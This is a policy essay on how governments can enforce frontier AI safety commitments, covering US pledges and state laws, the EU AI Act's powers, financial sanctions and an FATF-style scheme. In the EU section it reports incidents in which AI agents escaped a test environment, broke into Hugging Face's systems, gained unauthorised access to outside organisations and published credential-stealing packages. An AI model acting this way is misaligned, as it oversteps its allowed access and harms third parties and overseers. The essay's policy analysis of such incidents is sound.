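The September text set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out, with SpaceX in place of xAI among the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting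 of the board committee that reviews compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These deadlines make a breach easier to see, as the ballast-tank rule did for oil tankers. The tanks also kept oil out of the sea, whereas hiring an auditor can prevent harm only after the audit is complete and someone acts on the findings. A developer that misses the December deadline may be embarrassed, but the accord specifies no penalty.

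### Why there is no penalty

All six signatories are American companies, so a lack of enforcement reach cannot explain why the Joint Commitment has no penalty. The June directive showed that *L*, the loss Washington can impose, is large, but *s*, the chance that the government punishes a breach it has found, is zero.

However, a president cannot simply fine a company for breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, which might cover a false safety claim, but Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. A general duty with a fixed penalty would need an act of Congress. Some members want binding rules, but Trump opposes federal legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus on it "elusive". Washington is unwilling because the president objects and Congress cannot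 agree, and extending the reach of American law abroad would resolve neither problem.

The Seoul list is more mixed, and the United States has much less power over Zhipu, which it has since put under export restrictions, than over OpenAI. Enforcement reach could therefore greatly affect what Washington can demand of the Chinese signatories. But it does not explain why eleven American companies signed a text that carries no penalty, or why Beijing did not require three of its own companies to publish.

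### Rivals abroad

The best defence of the reach explanation is that a government gains little by binding its own developers while foreign ones stay free. It gains less safety if a rival releases the dangerous model anyway, and it loses more if the rival takes the lead. On this account, Washington's lack of power over Chinese companies makes it less willing to use the power it has at home. Trump's remark in May about the American lead fits this, as do the companies' conditions for a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that each can verify.

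This argument is strong when applied to a pause. A developer that stops alone could lose its position, and its government could reasonably fear the same. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what both sides would stop and how each would know that the other had stopped.

The argument is much weaker for the duties in these two pledges. Hiring an auditor or publishing a framework costs a frontier developer very little. Even a compulsory review need not shorten a developer's lead by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers are eight months ahead and a review delays each release by one month. If they keep training the next model during the review, their lead in released products falls to seven months and doesn't shrink further with each new model. A review that also held up training would shorten the lead more, and so would one that officials let drag on, which is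 perhaps what opponents fear.

Some of the harm is also domestic. An American rule might prevent the damage caused when an American model breaks into an American company's computers, whatever Chinese developers do. The government seems to have accepted something like this argument in June, when it restricted two of the most capable American models even though no foreign government had agreed to do the same. Competition with China explains why Washington avoids burdensome obligations, but not why there is no penalty for skipping the easy ones.

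### Hardening into law

Defenders of voluntary rules can also reply that it is too early to judge them. Soft rules let companies and officials learn what works, and legislators can add penalties later. The ozone agreements developed this way. The companies that made pledges to President Biden in 2023 intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, accepts this use of soft law but warns that treating it as permanent could leave "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

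Some American states have made commitments like Seoul's legally binding. California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, sixteen months after the Seoul summit, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, in 2026. All three require large developers to assess severe risks, take measures against them and publish a safety framework, much as the Seoul pledges did. Some of the laws go further, such as New York's, which requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

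CSIS also traces which provisions were dropped from state legislation. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on computing providers. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown provision. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 and then removed it. The first version of the RAISE Act also included it, but New York's legislators took it out after fierce opposition. Under both laws, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside auditors. Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluation. In September 2026, six companies promised Trump the kind of audits that the California and New York legislatures had decided not to require.

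The penalties are small as well. S.B. 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Even if detection and punishment were certain, one fine would deter only a breach worth less than $1 million to the developer, although several violations could add up. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague drafting, because developers write the frameworks that courts would apply, and a developer that promises to pause "as appropriate" is hard to fine for not pausing. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. However, these frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits, and four of the five developers had weakened their promises to pause.

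California's experience therefore partly supports the hardening argument. Publication has become a legal duty, but the promise to hold back a dangerous model still depends, as it did in Seoul, on wording the developer chooses. CSIS is more favourable and sees the states as useful testing grounds, where modest rules that resemble industry practice have passed and heavier ones have failed.

Federal policy has mostly moved against state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his March 2026 proposals for federal legislation would override many of them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that members of both parties had released a draft federal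 framework that would temporarily displace some state rules. Such a federal law could extend the state duties nationwide with heavier fines, or replace them with something closer to the September pledge.

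## The European Union's AI Act and access to its market

Unlike the US federal government, the EU has a binding law on frontier models, but most of the companies that train them are American or Chinese. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only Mistral is based in the EU. The others have to take the law seriously mainly because they want European customers.

### How the Act covers a developer abroad

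The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. OpenAI therefore owes the same duties as Mistral. This claim of jurisdiction is fairly modest because it depends on the provider entering the European market, but in practice a developer can meet many of the duties only by changing what it does in California or Beijing.

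Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission of the model, assess and reduce the risks, run evaluations, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

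Under Article 51, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as having systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold in under twelve days. The threshold is easy to apply because it is a single number the developer knows, but it will become outdated. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, makes this criticism of California's threshold, which is ten times higher, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. More efficient training will probably soon produce models that fall below that threshold and are more capable than today's best. The Commission can reduce the problem by designating a model below the EU's threshold as having systemic risk.

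A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes. The provider or this representative must supply any information the Commission requests. This gives officials a contact in Europe, but they may have no assets to seize there, because the representative can be an outside firm that handles compliance for many clients.

### From an information request to a recall

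The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A developer therefore can't turn to a more lenient regulator in a member state.

The usual first step is a request for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials may talk to the company before sending the request, which must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

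If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or access to its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

Under Article 93, the Commission may require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It may also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers its own commitments in talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding, which nobody could do with the Seoul commitments.

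The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), all these powers start on 2 August 2026. The developers' duties began a year earlier.

The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI did not move that date. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the omnibus postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those for products with their own safety laws, to December 2027 and August 2028. While the amendments were still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that this delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article 91.

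For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission (2025). This delay probably exempts few of the most dangerous models, because frontier developers replace their best models so often.

### The first four months

For a year, developers had obligations but the Commission could not punish them, which provided a small test of compliance without penalties. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in March 2026 an official complained that the larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. The absence of a penalty explains this better than poor detection or vague drafting, because the missing summaries were easy to notice and the duty to publish them was clear.

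The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the training summary.

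The AI Office then faced a harder case after two sets of incidents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office then sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

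In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By early December it had announced no such orders or fines. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of fines does not yet show much about the Commission's resolve.

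Staffing is a more immediate concern. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare. A small team can send letters to every developer, but it can probably evaluate only a few models thoroughly, and a developer may release a new model before the team finishes. This lowers *p*, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, however large the fine.

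### Fines and the loss of the market

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be over $12 billion. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

A company that sells little besides AI models would face a much smaller fine. The Commission could fine a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion at most €600 million. If the developer gained €1 billion by releasing a model before finishing a required evaluation, it would still be €400 million better off after paying the maximum fine.

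Losing the whole EU market would cost the same developer €3 billion of revenue a year. Some of that would be offset because it would no longer have to pay for the computing that serves European customers. If it keeps 40 per cent of the revenue after such costs, the lost profit is €1.2 billion a year, twice the maximum fine. More generally, let *e* be the EU's share of turnover and *m* the margin on those sales. A year's exclusion costs more than the maximum fine when

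*e* × *m* > 0.03

A developer with a 40 per cent profit margin would lose more from a year's exclusion from the EU market than from a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if the EU accounted for more than 7.5 per cent of that turnover. A longer exclusion would increase the loss, whereas the developer pays a fine only once.

A recall of Alphabet's Gemini models would not stop the company from selling advertisements or phones in Europe, but the Commission would calculate a fine on all its revenue. The fine is therefore probably a stronger threat to a large technology group than the loss of the European market for its models, while a company that specializes in AI has more to lose from exclusion from that market.

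Excluding a model also harms Europe more than fining its developer does. European companies that have built products on the model would have to switch to another, and hospitals or banks that use it to find flaws in their software might lose it at a bad moment. Developers know this, and may doubt that the Commission would recall a popular model. Keeping a new model off the market would do Europe much less harm, because nobody there depends on it yet. Developers are therefore more likely to believe that threat, at least if European customers can do without the model for a few months.

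In other respects, market access is well suited to the task. The Commission can restrict a single unsafe model and lift the restriction once the developer fixes the problem. A developer that cooperates can expect to keep selling, so the threat of restriction gives it a reason to be careful.

### Models that stay off the European market

The Act applies least clearly to models that a company uses only internally. LawAI explains that the Act applies, in essence, to models on the EU market, and that it is less certain to apply to a model still under development or in internal use. This question came up at once with the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to Constantin, some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

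LawAI suggests that the Act could still apply to the incident because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. A proper report would then have to cover the internal model too. LawAI also mentions a view that the duties apply throughout development if the company plans to release the model in the EU, although the Commission cannot enforce them until launch. Neither argument would apply if the developer never meant to sell any of the models involved.

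The Act's definition of the "serious" incidents that developers must report is also a problem, because its drafters wrote it for AI systems and never adapted it for models. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property appears to mean physical objects, and the attack on Hugging Face did no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

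It is still unsettled which models the Act covers and which incidents a company must report, and heavier fines would not resolve either question. The Commission can put pressure on OpenAI because the company wants European customers. These gaps therefore support the critics who blame the rules rather than the reach of enforcement.

A developer that sells only outside Europe, by contrast, has no business there to lose. Article 2 covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but the duties on general-purpose models apply only to models placed on the EU market. If a Chinese company trained a dangerous model and sold it only in China, the AI Office would have no legal authority over it and no EU sales to block.

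Freely downloadable models fall in between. Under the Act, releasing a model for free counts as placing it on the market if the release is part of a commercial activity. The exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. A foreign developer that offers such a model to Europeans is therefore subject to the full duties, even if it earns nothing in Europe. But if it has no sales, staff or bank account in the EU, the Commission will struggle to collect a fine, and a recall can't delete the copies that users have already downloaded. The reach explanation is right in this case, because the rule applies and a breach would be visible, but the developer would face almost no penalty.

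### Refusing, leaving and pushing back

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following its companion Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act still applies to it. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects a provider either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Signatories gain a clearer idea of what officials want and, as the Commission has put it, "increased trust". Refusing to sign is less defiant than it may appear, because the company must still show by its own methods that it has met the law.

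A developer can avoid most of the Act by leaving the EU market, but withholding a single model costs much less and lets the company complain publicly while its other products stay on sale. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. If a withheld model is unsafe, its absence gives Europeans some protection, but people elsewhere can still use it to attack them.

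Europe may also need the models more than a developer needs Europe. One sign of this is the Euronews headline *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe, when the Commission could not yet compel a company to grant access. Since August it can, but only within the limits of the Act. If a company withdrew, European defenders would lose a tool they may want more urgently than regulators want a test report.

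The American government can also discourage enforcement by threatening to retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules that he considered discriminatory. Less than two weeks later, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. The fine is reasonable evidence that the Commission will penalize an American company despite American pressure. It is weaker evidence that the Commission would order a leading AI model off the market, because the fine did not deprive Europeans of anything. The Commission also seems to be watching American politics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes it as eyeing a global AI deal after the US midterm elections, while civil society groups urge European leaders to back full enforcement.

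### The Brussels effect and the London effect

Caputo and colleagues argued that a domestic law can also change what foreign developers do abroad without any direct claim over them. They hoped a British law on frontier AI would have a "London Effect", and that other governments would copy it if it set out good practice. Influence of this kind would avoid many of the disputes over jurisdiction that arise when a state tries to punish conduct elsewhere.

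The name adapts the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012 for the EU's ability to set global standards through its own market. A company that must meet a strict rule in Europe may find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Bradford thought the effect required a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to vary by region.

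Some of an AI developer's work fits the last condition well. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If it evaluates the shared model for the AI Office, Americans benefit too, and if it improves its security against theft of the model, the protection covers every market. Other duties are much easier to confine to Europe. A developer can show a warning only to European users, block a feature in Europe or release the model there six months later. The effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security before release and weakest for how the product behaves afterwards.

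Britain would have less leverage over developers than the EU, because its market is smaller and a developer would lose less by staying away. Caputo and colleagues thought Britain could also attract developers through its AI Security Institute, which they considered the world leader in evaluating frontier models. Developers might want the institute's approval if customers and other governments trusted it. But Caputo and colleagues conceded that no single state could create the system of mutual safety assurances they wanted.

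The evidence for either effect on frontier AI is thin. The London effect was a prediction about a bill that the UK government was still preparing. The Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks ahead of the EU's compliance deadlines, which may reflect the EU's influence, but American deadlines were approaching too.

Incident reporting is a more specific example. LawAI notes that American state laws may not have required the report OpenAI made to the AI Office, and that the EU can pass some of what it learns to regulators in the United States. American officials could therefore learn about an American company's model through a European rule. OpenAI has since called for common global standards for incident reports. But it left the RubyGems incident unreported, so its practice was uneven even in Europe. A developer that applied the Act's safety duties to an internal model it never planned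 to sell in Europe would be better evidence of a Brussels effect, because that is the kind of model for which it could most easily have argued that the law did not apply.

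## Dollar clearing and financial sanctions

The EU's AI Office has little power over a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe. The US Treasury may still be able to penalize that developer, even if it has no American customers, because companies all over the world pay one another in dollars and most large dollar payments between banks pass through New York.

### One payment through New York

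Suppose a developer in Hangzhou owes a Malaysian data-centre company $20 million for renting servers. Neither company has an office in the United States. The developer banks in Shanghai and the Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur. Each of those banks keeps its dollars at an American bank in New York, in a correspondent account (an account that one bank holds at another).

1. The Shanghai bank takes $20 million from the developer's account and sends its New York correspondent a message naming the payer and the payee.
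2. The New York correspondent deducts $20 million from the Shanghai bank's account and sends it to the Malaysian bank's correspondent, through either a private clearing system called CHIPS or the Federal Reserve's own system, Fedwire.
3. The second New York bank adds $20 million to the Malaysian bank's account.
4. The Malaysian bank credits the data-centre company.

US jurisdiction applies to the second and third steps, which take place on the books of American banks in the United States. If the Treasury has blocked the developer's property, the first New York bank must freeze the $20 million instead of passing it on. If the Shanghai bank left the developer's name out of the message to avoid the freeze, it would cause an American bank to break the law, which is also an offence under US law. Ryngaert's doubt about whether clearing is a strong enough link under international law does little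 to help the developer, because the New York banks must obey US law regardless.

Some dollar payments never reach New York. If two companies have accounts at the same bank in Kuala Lumpur, the bank can move dollars between them on its own books. But a bank that does much of this business will eventually have to pay a customer of another bank, and then it needs a correspondent bank.

### BNP Paribas

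From 2004 to 2012, the French bank BNP Paribas hid payments of this kind from American banks. According to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, it moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for clients in Sudan, Cuba and Iran that were under US sanctions. About $6.4 billion of that was for Sudanese clients, including about $4 billion for a state-owned financial institution.

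BNP Paribas sent Sudanese payments through a set of "satellite banks" so that American banks could not see who was behind them. When American banks blocked some Cuban payments in 2006, BNP Paribas removed the references to Cuba from the messages and sent the money again as a lump sum. It continued even after its own lawyers said the conduct was illegal.

In 2014 the bank agreed to pay $8.97 billion and plead guilty to conspiring to violate two sanctions laws. New York's financial regulator also required it to part with 13 employees, including the group's chief operating officer. For one year the bank could not clear dollars through its New York branch and other affiliates for the business lines central to the misconduct.

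BNP Paribas had strong reasons to submit. It had a branch in New York, which the state's regulator could close, and many of its customers elsewhere needed dollars every day. The bank could survive the penalty, even though it was larger than its 2013 profit, but losing all access to dollars might have ruined it. Financial Planning's *BNP Paribas to Pay $8.8B in Sanctions Probe Plea Deal* reported that the fallout had reached the highest levels of the French state. President François Hollande raised the case with Barack Obama, who replied that he did not interfere in prosecutions. France could not supply the bank with another source of dollars.

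The threat of such a penalty had not deterred the bank, though. If it earned 1 per cent on the payments, an invented figure, its gain was about $88 million and the penalty was roughly a hundred times as large. Even with a 2 per cent chance of paying it, the expected penalty would have been more than the gain. Either the bank thought detection almost impossible or, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected, nobody there made the calculation. In either case, increasing *L*, the loss from punishment, does little to deter.

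### Secondary sanctions

If the developer in Hangzhou pays in yuan, the payment need not pass through New York. Secondary sanctions cover this case because they don't require the transaction to have an American link. The Treasury can tell a foreign bank that it will lose its correspondent accounts in the United States if it handles the developer's payments in any currency. A bank that earns $500 million a year from its dollar business and $5 million from the developer will almost certainly drop the developer.

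The threat of losing access to dollar clearing fails against a bank that does little business in dollars. In 2012 the United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, for its dealings with Iranian banks. Kunlun went on handling payments for Iranian oil, while China's largest banks kept their access to dollars. Beijing could do the same for an AI developer by having one expendable bank take over the developer's accounts.

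Several governments have built payment systems that avoid the dollar. Britain, France and Germany set up one, INSTEX, in 2019 so that European companies could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Most large European companies had far more business in the United States than in Iran, and INSTEX did nothing to protect that business.

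China's system, CIPS, is more substantial. It has cleared cross-border payments in yuan since 2015 and suits a developer whose suppliers accept the currency. Foreign suppliers are often less willing to, because China's capital controls make yuan harder to move and invest. The dollar was still on one side of about 89 per cent of currency trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements. In April 2026, China's State Council also issued two regulations against foreign sanctions and export controls that it considers improperly extraterritorial, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026). A Chinese bank that dropped a developer to satisfy the US government might now have to answer to the Chinese government.

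### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate is that sanctions succeed 34 per cent of the time. It comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues examined 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. The success rate was about half when the sender's demands were modest.

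Robert Pape (1997) thought this far too generous. He accepted only five of the 40 successes that an earlier edition claimed in 115 cases. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and in eight more he found no evidence that the target had conceded. Daniel Drezner (2003) pointed to an error in the other direction. A list of imposed sanctions leaves out many successes, because targets often give in to a believable threat before anyone imposes sanctions.

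These studies mostly concern demands on governments, and the BNP Paribas case shows that a company can be much easier to pressure. Admitting outside testers is also a modest demand. But a developer that its government regards as a national asset may get subsidies, domestic customers and a bank willing to serve it, and would then behave more like a state under sanctions than like a French bank. A success rate of a third is probably too low for developers without that support and too high for those with it.

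### Which developers need dollars

Chips are the most obvious purchase for a financial sanction to block. Nvidia charges in dollars, and Entity List restrictions apply to goods rather than payments, but a financial sanction would add little because US export controls already determine which Nvidia chips a Chinese developer may buy. Huawei sells its chips to Chinese developers for yuan, so those sales don't need dollar clearing.

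Cloud services abroad are a better target. A developer that rents servers in Malaysia or the Gulf probably pays in dollars, and the cloud provider probably has American suppliers and lenders it doesn't want to lose. The provider might therefore cut off a sanctioned developer, even one that offered to pay in another currency.

Washington restricted investment before it considered sanctions. According to AlixPartners, a Treasury screening programme for American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies took effect in January 2025, and a law expanded it that December. The original rule prohibited Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, however careful the company is. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk.

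Companies differ greatly in where they earn their revenue. When MiniMax and Zhipu prepared to list in Hong Kong, MiniMax earned most of its revenue outside mainland China and Zhipu most of its revenue inside. Suppose that two developers each have annual sales of $1 billion and a profit margin of 40 per cent, but one makes 70 per cent of its sales in dollars and the other 10 per cent. If sanctions wiped out all the dollar sales, the first would lose $280 million of profit a year and the second $40 million. The second might well accept that loss rather than delay an important model.

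Developers that give their weights away are harder still to constrain with sanctions. PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had based its latest product on an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sanctions could stop Anysphere from paying or contracting with Moonshot, but, like an EU recall, they would not remove copies already downloaded. They could still hurt Moonshot by cutting off its paying customers and foreign investors, but preventing the release itself would take a different tool.

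A state laboratory that spends its own government's money on domestic chips needs almost no dollars. A developer in Canada or France could hardly operate without dollars, but its own government would probably enforce commitments more willingly and with less disruption than the US Treasury would.

### What US law allows

Most American financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, explain that the statute gives the president broad power over economic transactions once he declares a national emergency. Presidents first used it mainly against foreign governments, but have since used it against terrorists, hackers and people associated with the International Criminal Court. The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad. A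 president could probably declare that foreign developers releasing untested models were such a threat, and judges have rarely questioned these declarations.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court read IEEPA more narrowly, holding that it does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The ruling leaves in place the power to block property and payments, because the statute expressly grants it.

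An exception for "informational materials" could matter more for AI. It bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict imports or exports of materials such as publications and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unsettled whether downloadable model weights count as informational materials. If they do, the president could use IEEPA to freeze a foreign developer's money but not to forbid Americans to download its model.

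The narrower Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the government to sanction foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government did not use it until February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). Congress could try to raise *s*, the chance of punishment, by making sanctions compulsory for unsafe AI releases as well, but the three-year wait suggests that officials would still decide when the duty applied.

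### Sanctions on AI companies so far

The United States has already put financial sanctions on AI companies. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese maker of facial recognition software, over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its share sale in Hong Kong, excluded American investors, and completed it before the end of the month. The company raised about $740 million, close to its original target, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers.

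In 2026 US officials began considering sanctions on developers of general-purpose models. In April Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a House bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models by querying them at scale, and consider sanctioning them under IEEPA, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their makers. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) adds that Chinese open models had become popular with American businesses because they were capable and cheap. Sanctions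 on Moonshot would therefore cost some American companies money, which makes the threat less believable.

The US government sanctioned an AI start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, on 19 October 2026. Its founder, Linwei Ding, is a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. The State Department also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" but did not say what they would be.

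The measures against the MiraclePlus funds appear in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that runs financial sanctions. They block the funds' property, prohibit large loans from American banks and bar Americans from investing significant amounts in the funds. They also prohibit currency trades and bank transfers involving the funds, but only those "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so a transfer in yuan between two Chinese banks falls outside the ban. Two of the funds are also called Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II. RMB is the abbreviation for the Chinese currency, and a fund that raises and invests yuan can probably manage without dollars.

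In all these cases the government acted, or threatened to act, over surveillance or theft. It does not appear to have imposed financial sanctions on any developer for skipping an evaluation or breaking a safety promise. An existing executive order on malicious cyber activity might cover a foreign developer whose agents broke into American systems, but it is unclear whether carelessness would be enough. A new order would be easy to write, and officials could license dealings with a developer again as soon as it admitted testers. It is less certain that they would, since Casey and colleagues found that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade.

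### The FATF as a model for AI

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed a way to apply financial pressure through many countries at once. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, whereas AI is developed by private companies that, like banks, operate on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

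Her model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She once chaired a group on risk for it. The FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* puts its membership at 40, including China.

The FATF enforces its standards through peer review. Officials from other countries study a country's laws, visit it to interview regulators, police and banks, and write a report that the members debate. They grade the country on 40 recommendations and on 11 outcomes, such as whether it convicts money launderers. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF may put it on the "grey list", which means it is monitored publicly and agrees to a plan with deadlines. The worst cases,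 such as North Korea, go on a separate "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against them.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but it can be expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduces capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, though results for individual countries vary widely. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, and foreign direct investment there rose in both 2022 and 2023.

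Wagman's version for AI would begin with a few shared norms about severe risks and turn them into outcome-based criteria. Panels of independent experts would judge whether companies and states met these criteria. Those that did would gain market access and trust, while the rest would face "escalating costs". She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to sustain the pressure.

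The analogy is weakest on the consequences of being listed. A bank cannot do international business without other banks, and those banks are wary of a grey-listed country partly because their own regulators might punish them as New York punished BNP Paribas. An AI developer can train a model without any other developer's help, and its customers risk nothing by using a model from a listed country unless their own governments pass a law against it. Under an earlier proposal by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), which also borrows from the FATF, an international body would certify countries, and states could refuse to export specialised AI hardware to those without a certificate. That would give the list real force, but through control of chips rather than anything resembling a banking network.

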